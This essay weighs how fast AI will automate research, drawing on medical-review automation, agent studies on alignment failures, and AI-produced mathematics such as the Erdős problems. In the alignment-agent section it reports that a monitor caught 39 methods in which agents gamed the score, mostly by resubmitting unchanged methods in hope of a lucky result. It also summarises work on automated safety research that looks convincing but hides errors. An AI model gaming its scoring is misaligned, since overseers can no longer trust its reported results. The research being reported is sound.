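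If a later review confirms an earlier one, the earlier one gave doctors the right answer for all the years in between. Bostrom measures an answer's value by how much sooner people have it, so the earlier review could be worth a great deal. More than half of the 2010 reviews went about seven years without an update, which casts some doubt on the premise that people will spend new research capacity on the same questions. This may be largely because an update can take as much work as the original review, an obstacle that AI could remove.

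### Tasks that come with a score

Cao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* that their system, otto-SR, had reproduced and updated a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in all, in two days. They said the same work would traditionally take about 12 work-years. Otto-SR uses language models to select studies and extract their data. According to the UBC Wiki, a reference site at the University of British Columbia, the models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, both far behind the systems available in late 2026.

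*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* first compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR picked out 96.7 per cent of the studies that the original reviewers had included, and the humans picked out 81.7 per cent. Both correctly rejected about 98 per cent of the rest. In a test of 4,495 data points, otto-SR copied 93.1 per cent correctly and the humans 79.7 per cent. For the 12 Cochrane reviews, a later version of the abstract reports that otto-SR screened 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies, where the original reviewers had found 64. The median number of studies it wrongly left out of a review was zero. Adding the extra studies made an effect newly significant in two reviews, and in a third an effect was no longer significant.

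Sceptics urged caution at the time, according to a Nature article relayed in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025). One reason for caution is that such a system can produce many false positives. With an error rate of 2.1 per cent on irrelevant studies, screening 146,276 citations would yield about 3,000 wrong inclusions, far more than the 114 right ones. Two people therefore reviewed every discrepancy before the results went into the meta-analyses.

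This makes it hard to say how large the AI uplift was. If one person had supervised the system for two days and nobody had checked anything, the uplift would have been more than a thousandfold. If two people had then spent three months checking, it would have been about 24-fold, which is still large. The later abstract leaves out both the two days and the 12 work-years, but a 2026 conference abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* still gives the two days. All these figures come from the system's developers.

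otto-SR also started with questions that Cochrane reviewers had already chosen and trials that other people had run. It took over searching for studies, selecting them and copying out their data, which is most of the labour in a review.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent ways to train bad behaviour out of other AI systems. The research came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves against people's intentions. Examples are deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies.

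For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 1/3 but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

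Five agents worked on each failure at the same time for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey that four other agents had prepared, and could see one another's results. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. The rules forbade copying answers from stronger models or using benchmark data, and the scoring program disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

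The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original, and in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that audits a model through simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea for each failure, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent's model use at $4 an hour and paid the participants $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for 6.4 hours cost $128, excluding processor costs, and one participant's eight hours cost $1,200.

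They rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans each submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. The best of 150 noisy scores will look impressive even if all the methods are equally good. With normally distributed noise, it would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations above the mean. The unseen benchmark and the audits partly guard against this, but they don't show what the 28 researchers could have achieved with the same chance to experiment. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas.

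Chen and colleagues then tested whether human ideas help the agents, which matters for the premise that later capacity won't depend on present work. In 30 runs the agents started from one of the human proposals, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point. Both sets did about equally well, so a day's unpublished thinking by an experienced researcher added nothing measurable. But all the agents read the same literature, and those years of published papers probably helped them. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though a single run is weak evidence. Also on sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on one earlier human approach.

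In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. That is striking for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was improving the model on the same kind of audit used to score it.

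A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods across all the runs. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods were among the reported results.

Anthropic's site lists the study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The word "well-characterized" in the other title is more accurate, because the agents had nothing to work towards without benchmarks. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Those agents also depended on a benchmark, which a program could score.

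### The same model without a score

In July 2026 a group based mainly at Princeton University tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a different kind of problem, open-ended research (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The group took the main questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The papers' authors graded the agents' work.

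Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for processors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and 9 of the 11 who answered expected them to. The agents dealt with every error except one, a fault in the software that ran them.

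The research itself was poor. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests that couldn't show whether they were right. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tabular data, objected that its agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents stopped before spending half of their money for model use.

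The agents could have their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewers never accepted a draft. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, although they needed to run a different experiment. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their judgements to train better AI researchers, and progress might then be quick. But they can't tell whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right each time.

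Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work on questions they had spent months answering in their own way. One grader, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had predicted in March 2026 that AI systems would not replace this kind of judgement for at least 18 months. But another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues have released their reviews and much of the agents' work for others to judge. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the result may not hold for long.

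Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The automatic score is the most obvious explanation, though the agents in Anthropic's study could also try far more ideas and learn from one another. A research team deciding what to defer could conclude that AI systems can already do the engineering for a paper like these, but that as of mid-2026 they couldn't be relied on to answer its research question.

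### Mathematics by the hundred

A proof is easier to check than most research because it is either valid or not. A computer can check it line by line if someone writes it in a language such as Lean. OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, a model it had not yet released. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computation needed to find the results would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model.

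Experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. If the experts are right, the recent papers were useful even though an AI system completed the proofs, because they made that system more productive.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, this time from a model it did not name. It withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

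About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's AI-written math papers have Lean versions, according to a figure from OpenAI's repository reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half the results were released without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that an independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

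Even a proof that passes in Lean needs some human judgement. Lean confirms that the argument proves the statement someone typed in, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they cared about and whether it matters. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* makes a similar point about assumptions and significance. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a formal check. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

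The release doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 groups answered one problem, they would cover about 9 per cent of the problems, but the company may have left out correct answers to minor questions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help people judge what kinds of mathematics they can safely defer.

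The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service at the time. Even if a fifth of the results turned out to be wrong, mathematicians working on well-known open problems would have good reason to wonder whether a machine will solve them first. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and said that its model had found it in about 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If the proof stands, the model may have overtaken their work, unless their allegation is true, in which case their work helped it succeed.

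### What makes a research task quick to automate

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), the note in which he made his 18-month prediction, Africa lists five properties that determine how quickly AI systems will take over a research task: whether people can check the output easily, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields a person has to combine.

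Here is roughly how they apply to the examples so far:

| Task | Checking the output | Specification | Feedback | Past examples | Fields combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a medical review | Fairly cheap; people recheck disputed studies | Full | Fast | Thousands of reviews | Few |
| Training out a known alignment failure | Cheap, by benchmark | Full | About half an hour of training | A large literature | One |
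| Proving a stated conjecture | Cheap once in Lean | Full | Fast if a computer can check steps | A very large literature | One or two |
| Answering an open question in AI research | Takes an expert days | Only the question | Hours to days | Many papers, few records of the choices behind them | One or two |
| Recommending a licensing law for AI | Disputed even among experts | Vague | Years, if it comes at all | A few comparable laws | Law, economics, engineering and politics |

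Africa groups research into four categories along these lines. He expected AI systems to take over nearly all technical execution, such as running a specified experiment, within six to twelve months, and open-ended technical work within one field later. He thought people would still do most of the work of turning a vague worry into a precise question for at least 18 months, with AI perhaps doubling what they could do, and that AI would take over strategic judgement last. Both 2026 studies with Opus 4.8 fit this order.

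His estimate for mathematics looks too cautious. He tentatively expected AI progress on well-specified theory to lag behind experimental AI research by about six to twelve months. Within seven months of his note, OpenAI had released its 722 manuscripts, and although many remain unchecked, they don't suggest that AI is lagging in mathematics. Mathematical work is easy to check and has a large literature, so applying his five properties might have led to a better prediction than the one he made. He expected a lag partly because good abstractions are hard to choose, but a model that receives a finished conjecture can skip much of that work.

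A project usually contains tasks of several kinds, which limits how much uplift it can get. Suppose AI speeds up a share a of the labour by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. The uplift for the whole project is then

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

The team writing the licensing report might spend 60 per cent of its time finding and comparing existing laws and the rest deciding what to recommend. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster but doesn't speed up the second, the uplift is about 2.5. If the first part takes 90 per cent of the time, the uplift is about 9. Even if AI did the first part instantly, that part would have to be at least 99.2 per cent of the work to reach the 125-fold uplift in this report's opening example.

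So AI can more easily redo a year of comparing laws than a year of thinking about what a law should do. A team could put off the comparison and start with the recommendation, though it may need some comparison to recommend anything sensible. Africa gives funders similar advice. He thinks they should stop paying mainly for people who implement other people's ideas and spend more on senior researchers with good judgement. He wants his own team to concentrate on formulating questions and setting direction, and to build tools for the rest of the work.

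The evidence from 2026 fits Ord's warning that AI systems may master engineering well before philosophy, but we can infer little from it about how long the gap would last.

AI systems may also produce work that seems to overtake earlier research but is worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does the research needed to make the next one safe. They argue that this could fail even if no system tries to sabotage the work. Alignment research includes tasks that people find hard to define and supervise, so results could be convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice. People would then be wrongly confident that the next generation was safe.

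The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts shows how an error can spread from one machine-written result to others. OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit, and the correction took a day. But a mistaken assumption in a safety assessment might remain until the assessed system had caused harm. A second, slower human analysis could still be useful in such a case, even if it addressed the same questions, because people would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

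### Who can use the systems

If companies with other priorities own the strongest systems, people may not use the new capacity for today's questions. Several researchers argued about this in April 2025 in the comments under Vladimir_Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), a post about research that AI systems might later continue.

Nikola Jurkovic thought that AI agents would probably pursue a line of research only if the leaders of an AI company respected it, so today's researchers should work on being credible to those leaders. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment theory, replied that company leaders would matter much less than that. He argued that no company had a lasting lead or kept its best models private for long. As long as one leading company kept selling access, outsiders could use nearly the best models for whatever research they liked.

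Lucas Teixeira answered that companies have far more computing power than anyone else. He expected them to keep most of it for their own projects once AI systems can do research and development, and outside efforts to become uncompetitive. Wentworth pointed out that several companies have plenty of computing power and that outsiders need only one of them to sell access. He also doubted that alignment research needs much computation. But Teixeira thought relative speed mattered most. In his view, if AI speeds up more dangerous kinds of AI progress even more than outsiders' safety research, finishing that research sooner doesn't help.

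They were partly answering different questions. Whether someone will redo a piece of today's research depends on how good the available systems are in absolute terms. If last year's model can compare licensing laws well, people can use it to redo that research even if a company has a better one. But the new research can only influence events if it arrives in time, and that depends on how quickly everything else is moving, including the work inside the companies.

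Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop offering their strongest models to the public because the models were too useful for cyberattacks, or because using them in-house had become more profitable than renting them out. Companies might instead sell only to large, vetted customers. Ruthenis also warned that a short delay in getting access could become a large disadvantage if progress accelerated.

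The faster research speeds up, the further a fixed delay in getting new models puts outsiders behind. Suppose outsiders always get a model 90 days after the company that built it. If research speed doubles every year, the company's researchers work about 19 per cent faster than outsiders. If it doubles every 90 days, they work twice as fast, and if it doubles every 30 days, eight times as fast. Outsiders' own tools would still be improving in each case.

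The 2026 studies support Wentworth on the research that outsiders could do at the time. Kirgis and colleagues paid public prices for the models their agents used. Chen and colleagues trained small, openly available models for half an hour at a time and have released their code, so a modestly funded university group could repeat most of their experiments. It could not repeat the one on the early version of Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic had that version. Research on making the newest systems safe may depend on access to models that only their developers have.

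Costs vary widely in mathematics too. OpenAI said the computation behind its first ten results cost about $2,000, which many university departments could afford. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI spent about $15 million on Navier–Stokes. Other mathematicians can check the answers in the October manuscripts, but they can't put their own questions to the model behind them, because OpenAI has not made it available to outsiders or given a release date. OpenAI also did not publish the prompts it used.

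Several mathematicians told Scientific American that certain problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that OpenAI's model, rather than its staff, may have posed them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Their suspicion, together with Buzzard's finding that fewer than a quarter of the manuscripts he examined were relevant, suggests that much new research capacity can go to questions that few people in a field were asking. A researcher whose question doesn't interest the owners of the best systems has less reason to expect someone to overtake her work.

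She may also be unable to use those systems when she wants to continue it. Ruthenis suggested that an organisation sympathetic to AI safety build a close relationship with a leading company now, so that it would be among the first to get research-level models and could share them with a range of trusted researchers.

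## Problem framings, definitions and unfinished theories

In most successes so far, from medical reviews to work on alignment failures, people chose the question and an AI system answered it. Posing questions and defining what would count as an answer may therefore stay useful longer than answering them.

An old mathematical problem shows the different things a researcher can contribute. Choose n positive whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 qualify, but 1, 2 and 3 don't, because 1 + 2 = 3. How small can the largest number be? Powers of two always work, and they make the largest number 2^(n−1), or half of 2^n. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18. Adamczewski and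 Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe what has happened to it since, and their account includes four kinds of work:

- Erdős's conjecture is a problem statement. It tells other people what to find out.
- A version of the conjecture in Lean is a definition that makes the problem checkable by computer. It fixes exactly what counts as an answer.
- A partial theory narrows the problem without settling it. In the 1950s Erdős and Leo Moser proved that the largest number must be at least roughly 2^n/√n, and in 1998 Tom Bohman published sets in which it is about 0.22 × 2^n.
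- A finished result settles the question. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra showed that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as anyone likes, so the conjecture is false.

AI-assisted work makes partial theories obsolete first, because people build them to reach an answer that an AI system may reach by another route. Some of a partial theory can still survive. Astra's sets beat Bohman's, but the bound that Erdős and Moser proved is still the best of its kind. Finished results are safer because redoing a correct proof adds little, though people still working towards a result may find that an AI system reaches it first. The problem statement stays useful longest, because Astra needed one to work on.

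### Directions for later AI researchers

Vladimir_Nesov's 2025 post applies a similar idea to AI safety research that people would need decades to finish. His main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions. He argues that people who expect AI to transform research within a few years shouldn't abandon such work as hopeless, because AI systems could continue it. People will have to tell those systems what to work on, and they can do this well only for lines of research they already partly understand. Even a very incomplete theory could serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement of what to pursue.

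This is an argument against the fourth premise, that later capacity doesn't depend on present work. A small improvement in direction could matter a lot if it applied to a huge amount of labour. Suppose AI systems later do the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years of safety research, and 10 per cent of it would be useful if they chose their own directions. If an unfinished theory raises that share to 12 per cent, it adds 20 researcher-years of useful work. If the theory is wrong and lowers the share to 8 per cent, it loses the same amount.

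Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on the post, worried about the second possibility. He asked how sure anyone could be that agent foundations was heading in the right direction, and warned that giving flawed theories to AI systems could entrench bad ideas. The experiments on alignment failures offer some support for this. Almost all the agents' methods against sycophancy built on one earlier human approach, so agents may stay close to whatever ideas people give them, though the approach was a good one here.

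He also estimated that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research by "probably a factor of 10". He gave no calculation. His main concern was that the same hours could go to testing present systems or to policy. After a tenfold reduction, the research would still be worth doing for someone who had thought it more than ten times as valuable as her next-best project. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing. That is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

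Jurkovic's point about company leaders applies here too, because someone has to choose to run the programme. If there is a one-in-four chance that anyone takes up the theory in the example above, the expected gain falls from 20 researcher-years to five. Jurkovic allowed that agents might recognise the value of an unpopular line of research and persuade the company to pursue it. But people would then be relying on the AI systems' judgement, and the unfinished theory was supposed to reduce that reliance.

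How much a theory helps also depends on the systems that receive it. If they choose research directions better than people do, they need little human guidance. If they are untrustworthy, as another commenter expected, a better prompt won't make their research safe. The argument is strongest for systems that people can trust to carry out research but not to decide what is worth researching. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July 2026 were roughly like this, because they could do the engineering but gave up good ideas after weak tests.

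Despite his objections, Charbel-Raphaël was willing to leave later systems a smaller amount of better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. A more sympathetic commenter likewise thought the most important things to hand over were a way to verify an approach and information about whether it could work.

### Defining what counts as an answer

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, came to a similar view while worrying that he was doing his research at the wrong time. He worked on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI system, and on detecting when a system behaves abnormally. Much of this work looked suitable for future AI systems to automate, at least in part, and he found it plausible that people wouldn't strictly need it to use those systems safely. If both were true, it would make sense to postpone the work until AI could speed it up.

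He thought two kinds of work were better to do now. The first was less speculative work that would help people use early AI systems safely. The second was work that people would need for later systems but that early automation would speed up less. Ideally, this second kind would be hard to automate safely but, once done, would let AI systems do much more.

His example is the definition of a good explanation. A researcher might claim that one part of a language model detects whether a sentence is a question. To test this with a method called causal scrubbing, she replaces that part's activity on one question with its activity on another. If her explanation is right, the model's output should hardly change. Once people accept a test like this, AI systems can propose thousands of explanations and keep those that pass. Until then, the systems have no reliable way to tell a good explanation from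 one that merely sounds good.

This would turn open-ended research into research that can be scored, where AI systems have done much better. It also makes a bad definition more harmful. If useless explanations can pass the test, the systems will find many of them, and people may mistake the high scores for progress. The licensing report has a similar problem. With a definition of a dangerous AI system that an inspector can test for, the two later analysts could use AI to compare hundreds of possible rules. But if the definition missed the systems that matter, every rule might miss them too.

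Jenner had reservations about acting on the distinction. Concepts are hard to develop without some experiments, so researchers may need to do automatable work now to support work that isn't automatable. Doing a task by hand may also teach them how to automate it. He also didn't trust his own forecasts of what AI would automate first, so he thought research priorities should shift somewhat, but perhaps not drastically.

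For much the same reason, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar exempt foundational questions from their advice to defer, since AI systems may be slow to devise good new concepts. They also think clearer concepts would help with decisions due soon, especially as AI makes old assumptions less reliable. They ask, for example, which AI systems, if any, to treat as entities rather than tools, and how to think about a system made up of people and several AIs. They also ask whether the familiar dangers, such as a takeover by misaligned AI or a coup, are the main ones or only the easiest to describe.

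One commenter doubted that this work was worth doing, but admitted that this might be a knee-jerk reaction to the word "ontology". Foundational work seemed to them the slowest to do and the hardest to judge. They couldn't see how to prioritise slow, non-urgent work that AI does badly, other than by trying to make AI better at it.

Both sides can cite the difficulty of judging this work. If experts can't agree whether a concept is good, developers will struggle to train AI systems to produce good ones, so human work may keep its value for longer. But the experts may also fail to notice that their own concepts are poor. Jenner's example is easier to defend than a general inquiry into what AI systems are, because researchers can find out fairly soon whether a definition helps them.

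The assumption that concepts will come later has some support. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, observes that recent AI contributions to mathematics all had a fixed objective and used a relatively fixed set of concepts. Mathematicians also decide which definitions to write down and which results deserve stating, and in Gangloff's view models don't yet explore in this way. Gangloff is interpreting past contributions rather than reporting an experiment, and most of those contributions came from people asking models to solve stated problems.

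### What happened to Erdős's problems

Erdős scattered his problems across more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, at first for his own use. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site had 1,217 problems by September 2026, with 652 still open. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, asked Bloom to pick the most significant and difficult of these, and his choices became a test set of 68 conjectures. He chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

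Each AI system had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers but had no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved the 1931 conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score because it cost $405. It went over budget because Epoch AI had at first underestimated the model's prices.

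With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five of the problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. The scores may understate what the models can do in mathematics, because a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before writing it in Lean. Formalising OpenAI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result.

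By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, or a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from manuscripts OpenAI released that month. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026), a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of only 1 to 2 per cent in January, mostly on easier problems. The January figure is the share of AI attempts that succeeded, while the October figure is the share of problems solved by anyone, but the change in nine months is still large.

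For Astra's five solutions, we can compare what people had before with what the model added. In the table, a graph is a network of points joined by lines, and colouring it means giving joined points different colours.

| Problem | What people had before | What Astra added |
|---|---|---|
| 1: how small the largest number can be if all selections have different totals | A lower bound from the 1950s and a construction from 1998 | A counterexample that beats the construction; the lower bound stands |
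| 74: whether a graph can need infinitely many colours if every finite piece is almost two-colourable | A suspicion that it can, however close the pieces are | A proof that three colours are enough if the pieces are close enough |
| 126: how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers | A lower bound from 1934 that grows like log n | A lower bound that grows like √n |
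| 548: how many lines force a graph to contain every tree (a connected graph without loops) of a given size | A proof for twice as many lines, and many special cases | A short proof of the full conjecture |
| 571: which growth rates are possible for the number of lines a graph can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proofs for many families of rates | A proof for every rate in the conjecture |

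The problem statements lasted, and the oldest was still a useful instruction to an AI system 95 years after Erdős first considered it. In problem 548, by contrast, decades of work on special cases lost most of its value as a step towards an answer once a short general proof existed. In problem 126, the new bound replaced one from Erdős's first paper with Paul Turán. For a million numbers, ignoring constants, it raises the bound from about 14 primes to 1,000.

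It is less clear that Astra ignored the earlier work. Bloom thinks it will take time to understand how the proof of problem 571 relates to the substantial literature on it. An earlier OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that the model used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. So an AI system may bypass the partial results on a particular problem while depending heavily on theory that people developed for other reasons.

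Mathematicians also kept working after the AI had finished. They substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Bloom has since recast the disproof of the 1931 conjecture in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he finds more natural.

The statements needed a lot of maintenance to last this long. Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each problem. An agent built by Google DeepMind resolved nine of the 353 formal statements it tried, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously solved. One of the others was ambiguous because it used the word "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that a set contains, which mathematicians measure in several ways. The agent disproved the claim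 on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open.

AI can already help with some of this maintenance. Of the 68 formal statements, 50 came from an existing library. AI systems translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom then reviewed them. Translating a clear question into checkable form is therefore becoming easy. Bloom still had to decide which question Erdős meant, or which reading was worth answering.

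His list also bears on the disagreement between Vladimir_Nesov and Jurkovic. AI companies used large amounts of computation on Erdős's problems partly because someone had collected them in one place, where they could serve as a benchmark. A written framing did direct later AI labour, as Vladimir_Nesov had predicted, but it did so because the companies wanted a benchmark, which fits Jurkovic's warning that the people with the computers have to choose the programme. An unfinished theory of agency doesn't provide a similar list of problems that a company could announce it had solved.

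Problem statements do better in the Erdős test than they would in most fields, for two reasons. First, Bloom selected these problems because they had stayed interesting. Many others were obscure until his website revived them, so most questions that people write down today may do worse. Second, a mathematical statement keeps its meaning, whereas a legal definition of a powerful AI system based on training computation could become useless within a few years if developers found ways to train equally capable systems with less.

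A statement also loses much of its value as a research question once somebody has settled it. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore". A quick solution is pure gain when people mainly want the answer, but mathematicians often value a problem for the techniques they invent while trying to solve it. In an open letter described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 28 Fields Medal winners warned that companies using open problems as benchmarks could close lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

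The unit distance result is a counterexample, because it quickly led to further mathematics, but it may not be typical. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested GPT models on 200 randomly sampled conjectures, and the mathematical contribution of their proposed solutions varied widely. Experts had not checked whether the solutions were correct, so this is only early evidence about what a typical machine solution adds.

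### Whether AI systems can pose good problems

If AI systems learn to choose good problems too, human framings will lose much of their advantage. Most recent effort has gone into solving problems. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) notes that developers have aimed discovery systems at constructing mathematical objects rather than choosing problems with good taste. The Erdős benchmark doesn't test problem choice either. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that in his own work, finding the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them.

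In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) used one AI model to write problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and another to criticise them until it found them acceptable. The critic checked whether each problem was new, logically sound and likely to reveal something deep. This produced 665 problems across 200 research topics. Chen and Jiang judged many of them unknown to experts and valuable for research, but "not so exciting", and none was comparable to the Poincaré conjecture.

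They judged the problems themselves and don't say how many passed their check, so this is weak evidence for the quality of the set. The standard in their last remark is also very high. Hardly any mathematician has posed a problem like the Poincaré conjecture, and a field can get a lot of use from merely good questions. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, which OpenAI has since surpassed.

In *PatternMiner* (2026), another AI agent finds conjectures through experiments. It trains small models on a narrow mathematical task, examines what they have learned and turns the patterns into conjectures. It then searches for counterexamples and can attempt a proof. Some of its conjectures have led to new results in algebraic combinatorics, a field that uses algebra to study counting and arrangements, which is better evidence than a list of plausible questions. Its developers say that proofs, once scarce,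 are becoming abundant, which makes good conjectures the scarce resource.

When AI systems can produce conjectures faster than anyone can read them, somebody or something has to select the good ones. Gangloff tested how well a program could do this with theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library. One test was to predict which theorems the contributors had listed as main results. Given a listed and an unlisted theorem from the same subfield, a simple statistical model ranked the listed one higher in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model used features such as the length of the statement and proof and the range of subfields that the proof drew on. A language model that saw only the statements reached 76 per cent, and the two combined reached 81 per cent.

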